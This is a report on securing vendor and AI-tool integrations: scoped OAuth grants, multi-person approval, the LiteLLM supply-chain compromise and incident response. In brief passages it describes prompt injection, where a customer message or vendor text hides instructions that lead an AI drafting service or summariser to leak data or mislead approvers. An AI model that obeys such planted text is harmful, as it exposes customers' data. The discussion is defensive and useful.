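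A service can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token is useless by itself. In one method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the vendor's program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the login service records the public key in the token. The program signs a short message with the private key for each request, and the receiving service checks the signature against the key in the token. Mutual TLS does something similar with certificates. Okta recommends both methods, but it has a commercial interest because its products support DPoP. DPoP is sound, but if the vendor stores the private key beside the tokens, an intruder will copy both. The key should be in hardware that signs messages without releasing it. The customer also can't turn on either method alone, because the vendor and the service that accepts the tokens both have to support it.

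A separate account gives the tool its own login and permissions. The Vercel employee connected an account that also led to Vercel's internal systems. If the employee had connected a second account that held only presentation files, the attacker would have had no obvious way to reach those systems. A separate account helps little, though, if its permissions are too broad. Cloudflare's Drift connection had its own user account, which had permission to read every support case.

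Keeping secrets out of reach limits the damage when all other defenses fail. Since the breach, Vercel has changed its form for environment variables. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, developers now choose between "Config", which they can read back later, and "Secret", which they can replace but not read. The running program still receives the secret, so an attacker who can change the program could make it print the value. For support cases, a company can scan incoming messages for anything that looks like a key, delete it and ask the customer to replace the key. If Cloudflare had done this, the attackers would still have got the text of the cases, but probably few or none of the 104 tokens.

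A small firm with a day for this should first turn on administrator consent, then move its secrets into storage that nobody can read back. Neither step needs the vendor's cooperation. Address lists take longer and are worth setting up for the few vendors with the widest access.

### From "allow all" to a minimal grant

Suppose someone in sales at the firm with the company assistant wants an outside AI service to turn contracts and notes into presentations. The service requests access to everything, and the administrator reviews the request one permission at a time.

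| The service asks to | The firm grants | What the product loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read, edit and delete all files | Access only to files the employee picks | It can't search old presentations for a good slide |
| Read, send and delete all mail | Nothing | It can't use email threads as background or send the result |
| Read and edit all calendars | Nothing | It can't prepare slides for tomorrow's meetings by itself |
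| Read the company directory | Nothing | The employee has to type colleagues' names and job titles |
| Work while the employee is away | Nothing, so it gets no refresh token | It can't update the sales figures overnight |

The product can still do what the employee wanted it for. Picking the files takes perhaps two minutes per presentation, and the employee has to attach the finished file to an email. Someone who presents the same figures every Monday will miss the overnight update, but the firm could allow it later through a separate account that can open only the sales spreadsheet.

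The ranking method used for the firm's other dependencies gives the original request 3 each for reading, changing and duration, and 1 each for dependents and removal, for a total of 6 × 5 = 30. The minimal grant scores 2 for changing, because the service could damage the chosen files, and 1 for everything else, for a total of 3 × 3 = 9. A thief who broke into the vendor could still take any file copies it had kept, but would find no lasting token for the employee's account.

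The administrator usually can't edit the list of permissions that a vendor requests. Some consent screens let users untick individual permissions, but the app may then stop working. If the vendor offers no smaller set, the firm can create a second account, share one folder with it and connect only that account. The vendor can then access that folder and anything the firm has shared with everybody. In many companies, people have forgotten how much is shared this way, so someone should log in to the new account and check what it can access before connecting it. The second account may also require another monthly licence.

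### When limits get in the way

Employees can fairly object that an assistant that can't read anything is useless, and that people who can't connect the tool they want will find another way to use it. Some assistants, such as the firm's own, need broad access because asking the user to pick the right contract first would defeat the purpose.

The worry about unapproved tools is also reasonable. Requiring administrator consent stops an employee from connecting a work account, but not from downloading ten contracts and uploading them through a personal account. The upload would expose only those contracts, whereas a token with full access exposes the whole mailbox and all the mail that arrives until someone revokes the token. But the firm can see and revoke access it has granted, and it may never learn about the upload. A company that refuses every request could reduce its exposure per tool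 but not know which tools its staff use.

Permissive settings don't prevent unreviewed tools either. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings let the employee grant everything, and the employee still used a product from a company that Vercel had no contract with. This one case doesn't show how often strict rules push people towards such tools, but it suggests that many people use whatever is easiest, so the approved route should be easy. The firm can allow login-only requests automatically, keep a short list of tools that are ready to use, and answer other requests within a day or two. When it refuses a request, it should name an approved tool that does the same job.

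If an assistant has to read widely, the firm can look for one that runs on the firm's own servers. Context.ai says its business product works this way and that the breach didn't affect it. The tokens then stay with the firm, so a thief who breaks into the vendor won't find them there. But the vendor's code runs inside the firm with the same broad access, so the firm has to check updates to that code as carefully as updates to an AI gateway. A firm without the staff to do that may be better off with a hosted assistant that can read the contracts folder but has no access to mail, personnel files or anything containing passwords.

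## Requiring more than one person to approve an integration

Vercel's settings apparently let a single employee give an outside product full access to a company account. Under multi-person approval, a change takes effect only after two or more authorised people agree to it. Banks have long used it for large payments, where one clerk enters the transfer and another releases it.

The rule is meant to stop one person from causing damage alone. An employee may believe a fake message from a vendor, approve a request without reading it, or skip a check because a customer is waiting. Occasionally an insider means harm. The rule also helps when an account is stolen, since a thief with one person's login still needs someone else's approval. It helps much less if one trick fools every approver or one thief has all the logins. In October 2026, an attacker had enough of LiteLLM's logins to request a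 release as one person and approve it as another.

### Where the second person comes in

Administrator consent for outside apps involves two people only when an ordinary employee makes the request. An administrator who wants a tool can often approve it alone, and in Microsoft Entra a single administrator can consent for the whole company. A firm therefore needs its own rule that administrators can't approve their own requests.

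In two-person code review, one developer proposes a change and another must approve it before it joins the main branch. This matters for integrations because many companies keep their package lists, agent settings and cloud permissions in the same repositories as their code. The protection depends on the repository's settings. On GitHub, an author can get a harmless change approved and then add unreviewed code, unless the project has chosen to cancel approvals when new code is added.

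SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, includes a "source track" that grades how a project controls changes to its code. At the top level, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, and the author can be one of them. Buyers can cite this level when they ask a supplier for two-person review, though it doesn't measure how carefully the second person reads the change.

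With staged publishing, the second decision happens at the registry. The build pipeline uploads a finished release, which stays hidden until a maintainer approves it. GitHub announced this for npm in late 2025, with a second login factor at the approval step, so a stolen pipeline token wouldn't be enough to publish. But the same maintainer can still upload and approve a release, so a project that wants two people involved has to arrange that itself.

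Cloud and identity products can apply the rule to their own administrators. Google Workspace can require a second senior administrator to confirm sensitive changes, such as weakening the login rules. Microsoft Entra can require administrators to get approval before receiving extra powers for a few hours. Amazon's cloud introduced multi-party approval in 2025, at first for recovering backups from locked storage. These features deserve more attention because whoever controls the administrator settings can usually switch off the other approval rules.

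### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

After the March compromise, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with stronger security gates. It also promised build provenance, and by September it had an updated SOC 2 Type II report to show customers.

An earlier mistake, on 27 May, undid this. Someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that ran its coding agents. Wang recounts that staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't make a key safe, because GitHub usually keeps the old version available to anyone who knows its hash, and other people may already have copied it.

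The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed to propose code changes on GitHub, so LiteLLM had given it a token from its GitHub organisation owner's account. A token that could only propose changes would have been enough. Wang adds that GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed the second login factor, so it doesn't ask for that factor again before sensitive changes.

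The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that day, the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of two repositories. These workflows sent out the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. According to Wang, the attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

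Eleven days later, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm", instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The repository that controls releases had strict approval rules, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved even with several stolen identities. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and pushed the change directly.

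LiteLLM's rules still required two people to publish a release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule because it wanted to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions. After that change, any two engineers could publish a release if one started it and the other approved it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it, and LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

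| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the branch rules and changes the pipeline's source |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
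| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The release appeared on PyPI at about 4:40 a.m. California time. LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to deal with the container images than with the PyPI release because it had to wake the people who could remove them.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes two files that ran whenever Python started. One stole credentials, using the same .pth method as in March, and the other opened a back door. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads and reports that someone was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. Users of the official container image, who were unaffected in March, were exposed this time. The attacker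 had replaced the images behind general labels such as "latest", so a firm could receive the malicious version without specifying its version number. LiteLLM says that customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

### Would the office device have stopped it?

If the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker would have needed the approval device in the office before dawn or, as Wang points out, could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule. Wang suggests that the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. This doesn't fully explain the choice, since the attacker had already made such an entry by overriding the branch rules. The change to the release source was in place by 11:08, half an hour before publication, and nobody stopped the release. The old rule would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, but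 that would have helped only if someone had been watching for it at that hour.

The company's first incident report said the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The later account doesn't support the word "independent", because the owner's token gave access to the engineers' tokens and could also be used to switch off the rules that those tokens couldn't satisfy.

The chain of events would have been easiest to stop in May. LiteLLM's staff had correctly decided that the key needed revoking, but the follow-up failed. A second person is useful here too. Someone other than the person assigned to revoke the key should close the task, after trying the old key to confirm that it no longer works.

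In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM addresses why the hardening after March didn't prevent the attack. In November it began signing releases without a stored key, which leaves no key to steal. But the October attacker used the pipeline to do the signing, and could have done the same with a keyless system. The release schedule may matter more, because fewer releases would reduce the pressure that led LiteLLM to relax the approval rule. On 2 November it announced changes to how often it publishes and a trial of a version with long-term support.

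### How much another approver adds

Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that hackers used compromised tokens to push and approve the packages. Requiring approval from two accounts doesn't guarantee that two people approve an integration, and even two people may make the same mistake.

Let *p* be the probability that one approver passes a bad request. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause defeats all the approvers together, such as a thief with everyone's tokens or an administrator who can switch the rule off. If the approvers otherwise make their mistakes independently, *n* of them pass the bad request with probability

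c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

The shared cause lets the request through with probability *c*. In the remaining cases, every approver has to make a mistake separately.

| Assumption | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, c = 0.05 | 24% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| p = 0.2, c = 0.01 | 20.8% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| p = 0.4, c = 0.05 | 43% | 20.2% | 11.1% |

These inputs are all assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves. With *c* at 5%, going from one approver to two cuts the risk by about 15 percentage points, and a third approver cuts it by only 3 more. No number of approvers can bring it below 5%. Reducing the probability of the shared cause to 1% with two approvers lowers the risk slightly more than adding a third approver.

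Three approvers can also pass more bad requests than two, because people read less carefully when they know others will check the same request. This happens if adding the third person raises each approver's *p* from 20% to more than about 34%.

To keep *c* low, the approvers need separate devices, and no single account should be able to approve for both or change the rule. A hardware key, a small device that its owner has to touch, is much harder to copy than a token in a configuration file. Approvers also need separate information. If the requester sends both of them the same screenshot of the consent screen, and it is doctored or outdated, it can mislead both. A shared AI summary of the vendor's documents can also mislead both, if the model misses something or follows text that the vendor hid there. At least one approver should gain nothing from approving quickly, so that approver can't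 be the manager whose launch depends on the tool.

Many hospitals have a similar rule that requires a second nurse to check certain medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 (1%) were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Where the policy required double-checking, the researchers found no significant link between it and fewer errors. The study had too few independent checks to show how well they work, but it does show that a two-person rule can rarely produce an independent check in practice.

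### How often reviewers notice a problem

The best evidence on review quality comes from code review. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better reviewers.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants a code change containing a common and fairly simple flaw. Many who missed it at first found it after a warning that the code was vulnerable, but 60 still couldn't. In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist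 as well brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change.

These experiments used strangers' code. Reviewers who know a project may do better, or they may do worse because colleagues trust each other and have their own work to finish. LiteLLM's incident reports describe a July 2026 change to how the gateway handled instructions for Claude, which passed testing and review even though it stopped the gateway from reusing earlier work on long conversations. Customers still got correct answers, so the only signs were a lower reuse rate and, for the teams that reported it, a bill two to three times as high. If reviewers miss an honest mistake like this, they can't be expected to catch a flaw that someone has deliberately disguised.

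Reading an integration request is easier than reading code, because the approver doesn't need to know programming to notice that a presentation tool requests permission to send email. Still, the experiments suggest giving the security reviewer one pointed question, such as "What could a thief do with this token?", instead of a forty-line form.

### Fatigue and delay

Approvers can tire of requests just as developers tire of their coding agents' prompts. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login prompts on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. The evidence from medicine is more systematic. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because the alert didn't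 matter for that patient.

Software companies also generate many requests. LiteLLM counted 583 bug fixes in its September update and 426 in October's. If the September figure covers a month, that is about 26 fixes per working day, not counting new features. The company's investor listed ten employees that spring. LiteLLM may have grown since, and AI now does some of the reviewing, but a second human can't closely review 26 changes a day and do much else.

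Requiring more approvers can delay an integration. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) found that half of the changes at Google got through review in under four hours. Most had a single reviewer, and the typical change was 24 lines long. A small firm can also keep its changes short, but it doesn't have thousands of colleagues who could review them. If each approver answers within a day 80% of the time, independently of the others, then 80% of requests are settled within a day when one approver is required, 64% when two are required, and 51% when three are.

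Slow approval is also a security problem, because people weaken rules that delay them. LiteLLM's office device was a strong control, but someone had to be in the right building to use it. When the company wanted to release faster, it removed that requirement. A second device in another building might have cost less than the exception did. A firm that expects to need faster releases at times should plan for them.

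### A procedure that a small firm can follow

For the 300-employee firm with the sales assistant, a one-page form and a few named roles could be enough. The requester explains what the tool is for and which data it needs. A business owner, who can't be the requester, is responsible for the tool as long as the firm uses it. A security reviewer checks the vendor and the permissions. If the data is sensitive, the data owner (the person responsible for those records) decides whether the tool may access them. An administrator then connects the tool.

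In a small company, one person may hold two of these roles, but nobody should give two approvals for the same request. A few simple tests are enough to sort requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Who approves | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Login only, or public data | An automatic rule, which records the connection | 12 months |
| Medium | Files the user picks, or read access to one ordinary store | Business owner and security reviewer | 12 months |
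| High | Personal or secret data, several stores, stored credentials, or the power to change records or write to outsiders | Business owner, security reviewer and data owner | 6 months |

The high tier requires three approvals despite the calculation because each approver answers a different question. The data owner may know nothing about tokens but knows which customer records contain medical details.

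An approval covers one app and a fixed list of permissions until a set date, when the administrator removes the connection unless the business owner has renewed it. The firm repeats the approval if the vendor wants more permissions or another type of data, or if the vendor's ownership changes. Otherwise a vendor could get a modest request approved in January and add mailbox access in March. Routine package updates can go through the lockfile and waiting period without anyone's approval, but a package that starts to need a new credential should count as a new request.

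The emergency path covers cases such as a model provider failing on a Saturday when the firm has no substitute. Two people from a short on-call list can approve a replacement by phone, using numbers the firm already holds so that an impostor can't supply one. The access ends after 72 hours, and someone who wasn't involved reviews it on the next working day. If the firm uses this path every week, the ordinary approval process is too slow. Cutting off a supplier should require only one person, because cutting off access by mistake is usually easier to repair than granting it by mistake.

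### One request from start to finish

A support agent at the firm asks for an AI service that drafts replies to customers. The vendor is three years old and has 20 employees. According to the request form, the service needs to read support tickets and the customer database, and to send replies. The request goes into the high tier because the service would read two data stores and write to outsiders in the firm's name. The head of support agrees to be its business owner.

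On Tuesday the security reviewer starts the connection from a test account and stops at the consent screen, which lists a fourth permission, to export contacts. The vendor explains that this is for a marketing feature and agrees to switch it off. The reviewer also objects to the permission to send email, because a customer could hide an instruction in a message and the service might then email someone else's details. The firm settles on a version that can only save drafts, which the support agent sends.

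The data owner looks at the request on Wednesday. A good reply requires order numbers, delivery dates and the earlier conversation, but not the payment notes or the scanned identity documents that some customers have sent. The database can't hide individual columns from the service, so an engineer spends the afternoon building a copy without the notes and documents.

By Thursday all three approvers have agreed. The administrator connects the service through a separate account and compares the consent screen with the approved list before accepting. The process has taken four days and perhaps eight hours of work, about half of it the engineer's. The support team loses automatic sending, the feature it had liked most in the demonstration.

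Three months later the vendor introduces automatic refunds and asks for permission to change orders. Because the firm requires administrator consent, the new permission can't take effect until the firm approves it. The finance manager, who owns the payment data, refuses. The drafts keep working with the old permissions.

The approval expires after six months. By then the head of support has left and nobody has taken over as business owner, so the administrator warns the team that the connection will end on Friday. The new head of support wants to keep it. The logs show that the service has used the customer database only for delivery dates, so the firm renews the approval only for the table that contains them.

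### Automatic limits instead of more signatures

A reasonable objection is that the firm should spend its effort on limits that a computer enforces. These limits apply as strictly to the five-hundredth request as to the first, at any hour, and don't depend on a tired person reading carefully. If LiteLLM had restricted the Agent Platform's token to proposing changes, the attacker could not have used it to rewrite the release process, however many approvals the process required. A pipeline that accepts code only from one repository, identified by its permanent number, would have rejected the lookalike. Customers that waited seven days before installing new releases never received version 1.107.0, because PyPI quarantined it in under two hours.

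People still have to set the limits and decide on exceptions. LiteLLM had an automatic limit on who could change its release process, which worked until the attacker used the owner's token to remove it. Software is also poor at judging purpose. It can refuse every app that asks for mailbox access, but a person has to decide whether a legal team has a good reason to need one.

The objection holds for most requests. A firm gains more from a narrow token or a fixed waiting period than from a third signature, and it should let automatic rules decide low-tier requests. It should reserve human review for the few requests with wide access and, above all, for changes to the limits themselves. Loosening a release rule for a week should require the same approvals as a new high-tier integration, plus a set date for restoring the old rule.

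Some services don't support this. On GitHub, an organisation's owner can generally change the protection rules alone, so anyone who controls the owner's account can remove a two-person rule for code. The firm can keep the owner's role in an account that nobody uses for daily work and protect it with a hardware key. It should never create a token from that account for a program to use. If the firm has only one administrator, a director or an outside IT provider can give the second approval for changes to the rules. That person may not understand every setting, but can phone the administrator to check that the request is genuine.

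## Detecting a compromised supplier and cutting off its access

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use. A customer who heard about the release when it was quarantined had less than three hours to cancel its keys before this began. Approval rules and waiting periods reduce how often firms install malicious releases, but some will still get through. The damage then depends largely on how fast a firm can find the affected machines and cancel the credentials they held.

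### What thieves do with stolen AI accounts

The October login attempts fit a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a stolen account at its owner's expense. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), attackers at first used only models that the victim had already enabled, but within months they were trying to enable others. Some wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people who were banned by AI companies or lived in countries under sanctions. Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost the victim over $100,000 a day, or about $17,000 for every four hours it goes unnoticed.

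Business Standard (2026) reports that CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker runs up the victim's bill to cause financial damage. A cap on model spending protects against both better than an alert does, because billing data can arrive hours late. But it doesn't protect the files and databases that the same login may open.

### Why a download count is not a victim count

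Like the March counts, Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October release probably includes many repeat installations. It also excludes anyone who received the malware in a container image. LiteLLM usually gets 97 million downloads a month, or about 230,000 in the 104 minutes that passed before the quarantine. Most installations that day therefore probably requested an older version.

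Estimates based on normal traffic can therefore be far too high. After the March attack, Okta used LiteLLM's monthly download total to estimate "hundreds of thousands" of malicious downloads, but PyPI counted just over 119,000. Counting the files stolen in that campaign also overstates the number of organizations affected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that 118,829 of the files were data dumps from build machines, which Hudson Rock tied to 2,488 business domains, an average of 48 each.

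A firm has to find out whether it installed the malicious version. If it did not, it only has to block that version. If it did, on a computer with an internet connection, it should assume that the attacker has its credentials, as LiteLLM advised in October. Five days after the release, Martin had found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach, but a firm that waits for such proof will probably cancel its keys too late.

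### How earlier victims found out

The first sign of the LiteLLM compromise in March was a frozen laptop. FutureSearch recounts that a code editor plugin installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency at 10:58 UTC, six minutes after its upload. By 11:09 the laptop was running about 11,000 processes, and its user forced it to restart. The restart interrupted the malware while it was installing a back door, leaving an empty file.

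The October malware caused no such crash. An outside researcher reported it 27 minutes after publication, almost an hour before LiteLLM noticed. In the Vercel case, one customer said the first warning was a notice from OpenAI about a leaked key. Cloudflare learned of the Drift thefts from Salesforce and Salesloft. The first known warning did not come from a victim's own security monitoring in any of these cases.

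A firm therefore needs someone to read outside warnings, including at weekends. Providers usually send them to the account's registered email address, which may belong to a developer who has left the firm. Changing it to a shared mailbox takes a few minutes.

### Signals worth watching

| Signal | Known case | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A program contacts a new outside address | Both LiteLLM attacks sent data to an address that imitated LiteLLM's | A supplier changes its hosting |
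| New start-up files appear | The October release added files that ran with every Python program | Some development tools add them too |
| Someone uses a token from a new place | Attackers tried Drift's token at Okta from an unapproved address | A vendor adds servers |
| An account suddenly reads in bulk | Attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes | A backup or a year-end report |
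| Model usage looks odd | Attackers checked which models stolen accounts could use | A developer tries a new model |

Connections to new outside addresses are the most useful signal on servers with a narrow job, because the firm can list the addresses those servers need and block all others. The block has to cover every program on the machine. Singh found that the October back door read its server's address from a file on GitHub, which most build machines contact all day. An alert for only the lookalike address would have missed the request to GitHub, although a strict list could still have blocked the next connection.

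The attackers spent five days counting records and looking up request limits before they exported the data from Cloudflare. An alert for those unusual queries could have come in time to stop the export, while an alert for bulk reading would have been too late. On an AI gateway, the equivalent is a request for the list of available models, which an application with a fixed model seldom needs. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have requested this list and searched the running gateway program for its master key.

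All these signals produce false alarms, but a decoy credential produces very few. The firm creates a cloud key that grants no access, leaves it among the real keys on a build machine and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. In October, such a key might have triggered the alarm that afternoon, because the attacker was testing Amazon logins. However, a decoy can only reveal a theft after it has happened, and the thief may try other keys first.

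### Which logs to keep, and where

After an alert, the firm can find out what the attacker did only if it has kept records of package installations, outside connections, logins, token use, permission changes, and requests to the secrets store and the AI gateway. For build pipelines, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) recommends logging logins, configuration changes and the handling of finished software, and collecting those logs in one place.

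Default logging settings are often inadequate. Amazon's standard event history goes back 90 days and doesn't show who read individual stored files unless the customer turns on extra logging. The key that LiteLLM had failed to revoke was exposed for 136 days before the attacker used it. A year of logs would cover such a delay, and storing them is usually cheap for a small firm.

Copies of the logs have to be kept where the monitored system's administrators can't delete them. In October the attacker began erasing the records of the malicious release 14 minutes after it appeared on PyPI. Logs also need protection because they can contain credentials. LiteLLM reported in March that one of its safety features could write users' API keys in plain text into spending logs, where administrators could read them.

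### The response, in order

The time targets below are measured from the first credible warning. They are judgements based mainly on the October timeline, and a firm without staff on call at night will miss some of them.

| Step | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Stop installs | 15 minutes | Block the bad version and pause all builds |
| Isolate machines | 30 minutes | Disconnect every machine that installed it, but leave it switched on |
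| Preserve evidence | Start within 1 hour | Copy the memory, disks and logs |
| Revoke, then replace credentials | 1 hour for the widest access, 3 hours for the rest | Cancel the old ones and give new ones only to clean machines |
| Rebuild | 24 hours | Wipe the machines and reinstall from versions known to be safe |
| Check what the attacker read | First answer in 24 hours | Search the logs of every system the credentials could open |
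| Warn customers | 24 hours | Say what the firm suspects and what customers should replace |

The isolated machines stay on because switching them off erases their memory, which may hold the only copy of the malicious program. The FBI also asks victims to keep the names and versions of the affected packages, a list of the exposed credentials and any ransom messages. One person can collect this evidence while another revokes credentials. If only one person is available, they should first revoke the credentials that give the broadest access, since the isolated machines can wait.

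According to Wang, LiteLLM assumed that the attacker had every credential it owned, locked its public registries, and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. The company's first explanation of the attack turned out to be incomplete, which supports that caution. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the first incident report, says LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an exposed installation. In a later account, Wang traced the attack to the unrevoked master key. If LiteLLM had replaced only the credentials implicated in its first explanation, that key might have kept working.

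Customers also need a way to tell a genuine warning from one the attacker sent. On 23 October, LiteLLM changed the key that signs its container images, but it did not report until 30 October that GitHub showed the change as verified. A supplier can avoid such doubt by agreeing with its customers in advance on a second channel, such as a named contact and phone number.

### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

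Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't recover what it has already sent, and it doesn't always remove the malware. Singh found that the October back door ran the credential-stealing program again every hour and could download more code. If a firm put new keys on the machine before wiping it, the attacker could steal those within an hour too.

Even reinstalling LiteLLM could start the malware, because Python's installer, pip, is itself a Python program. According to the Korean summary, LiteLLM advised deleting the malicious files before installing a clean version.

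Changing a password has a similar weakness, because many tokens keep working afterwards. Some stolen credentials have no password to change. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that on cloud servers the malware also requested the temporary credentials that the provider issues to the server. These can work elsewhere for hours after the server is deleted, so the administrator has to tell the provider to reject any issued before a certain time.

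The malware also took passwords saved in browsers and the model-provider keys in LiteLLM's database. The firm therefore has to replace every credential the machine could reach, including those in a separate vault that the machine had permission to open. SOCRadar gives the same advice for the March attack.

### Twelve credentials on one build machine

Suppose the firm with the sales assistant finds that its build machine installed the October release. The machine held 12 credentials, and one administrator needs about five minutes to revoke each.

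| Order | Credentials | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Cloud administrator login, secrets-vault token, code-hosting token, AI gateway administrator key | Each can create or reveal other credentials, or change the code that handles them |
| 5 and 6 | Package-publishing token, container-registry login | A thief could send malware to the firm's customers |
| 7 and 8 | Live database password, server login key | They expose customer data, but work only from the firm's network |
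| 9 and 10 | Email-sending key, model-provider key with a $200 cap | A thief could send fraudulent mail or spend up to $200 |
| 11 and 12 | Test-database password, chat token for build notices | They reach only invented data and one chat channel |

The administrator should revoke the cloud administrator login first because a thief could use it to create a new account that still works after the original is cancelled. The administrator should then delete any accounts and keys that nobody at the firm recognises. The database password can wait half an hour because, as Okta notes, the harm from a stolen token depends partly on whether it works from the attacker's location. Cancelling the password immediately would also shut down the live service, so the administrator should prepare its replacement first.

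Revoking the 12 credentials takes an hour, but the vault token could open 30 more secrets. One person would need three and a half hours to revoke all 42, which is longer than October's victims had between the quarantine and the first known login attempts. The vault's log shows which secrets someone read after the infection, so those should be revoked first. A second administrator would halve the time, and a script prepared in advance would reduce it much further.

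### Stolen credentials that surface months later

In July the FBI warned that criminals linked to TeamPCP were "likely to weaponize" the stolen data and credentials long after the first compromise. The same week, *Warning Over "Industrialized" Cyber-Attacks by Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reported that a ransomware group had teamed up with TeamPCP, so the people who use a stolen key may not be the ones who stole it.

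Stolen passwords can keep working for years. In 2024, criminals used them to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a data-storage service. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, traced some of the passwords to malware infections as early as 2020. They still worked because nobody had changed them and the accounts didn't require a second login factor.

A firm that installed a malicious version in March should therefore check again even if it saw no misuse that month. The FBI recommends that the firm search its GitHub organisation for repositories named "tpcp-docs" or "docs-tpcp", which TeamPCP's worm creates with stolen credentials. Finding none doesn't prove that the firm is safe. Firms that write no software can be affected through their vendors, as WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* tells American water utilities. A firm that asks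 its vendors about LiteLLM should also ask when they replaced their keys.

Forgotten access creates the same risk without any malware. In 2018 Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, gave an executive access to its code repositories for a one-day programming event and never removed it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, an intruder got into that account in 2020 with a password the executive had reused, found database credentials in the code and took data on about 2.5 million customers.

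An OAuth grant to a former vendor can last just as long, because ending a contract or deleting a user account at the vendor doesn't necessarily cancel the grant. Every three months, an administrator can list the grants that nobody has used for 90 days and remove any that have no owner. This will occasionally break a tool that someone needs only at the end of the year, but reconnecting it takes minutes.

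### Removing a vendor

A contract's end date should trigger a task for a named person. Free tools have no such date, so when the firm's approval of one expires, the tool's owner at the firm should decide whether to keep it.

1. Search the inventory and the logs for everything the vendor can reach, including connections that employees made themselves.
2. Export the data the firm needs and move the work elsewhere.
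3. Revoke each OAuth grant at the service that issued it, such as Google or Salesforce. A "disconnect" button on the vendor's own site may leave the grant in place.
4. Cancel every key that anyone pasted into the vendor's settings.
5. Remove the vendor's guest accounts, shared folders and approved network addresses.
6. Uninstall its packages, editor extensions and agent tools, and delete any web addresses of the firm that still point to its servers.
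7. Get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the firm's data, with a date for the backups.
8. Try one of the old keys to confirm that it fails, and watch for attempts to use the others for a month.

The firm should keep the former vendor's inventory entry and mark it as closed. If the vendor later announces a breach, the firm will need to know which data the vendor held.

### A day without one supplier

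A firm can only guess how quickly it could remove a supplier until it has tried to run without it. The firm with the company assistant could rehearse running without its AI gateway, which ranked highest in its inventory and serves eleven applications. It should first practise on something minor, such as the meeting note-taker, to find out whether the contact list works.

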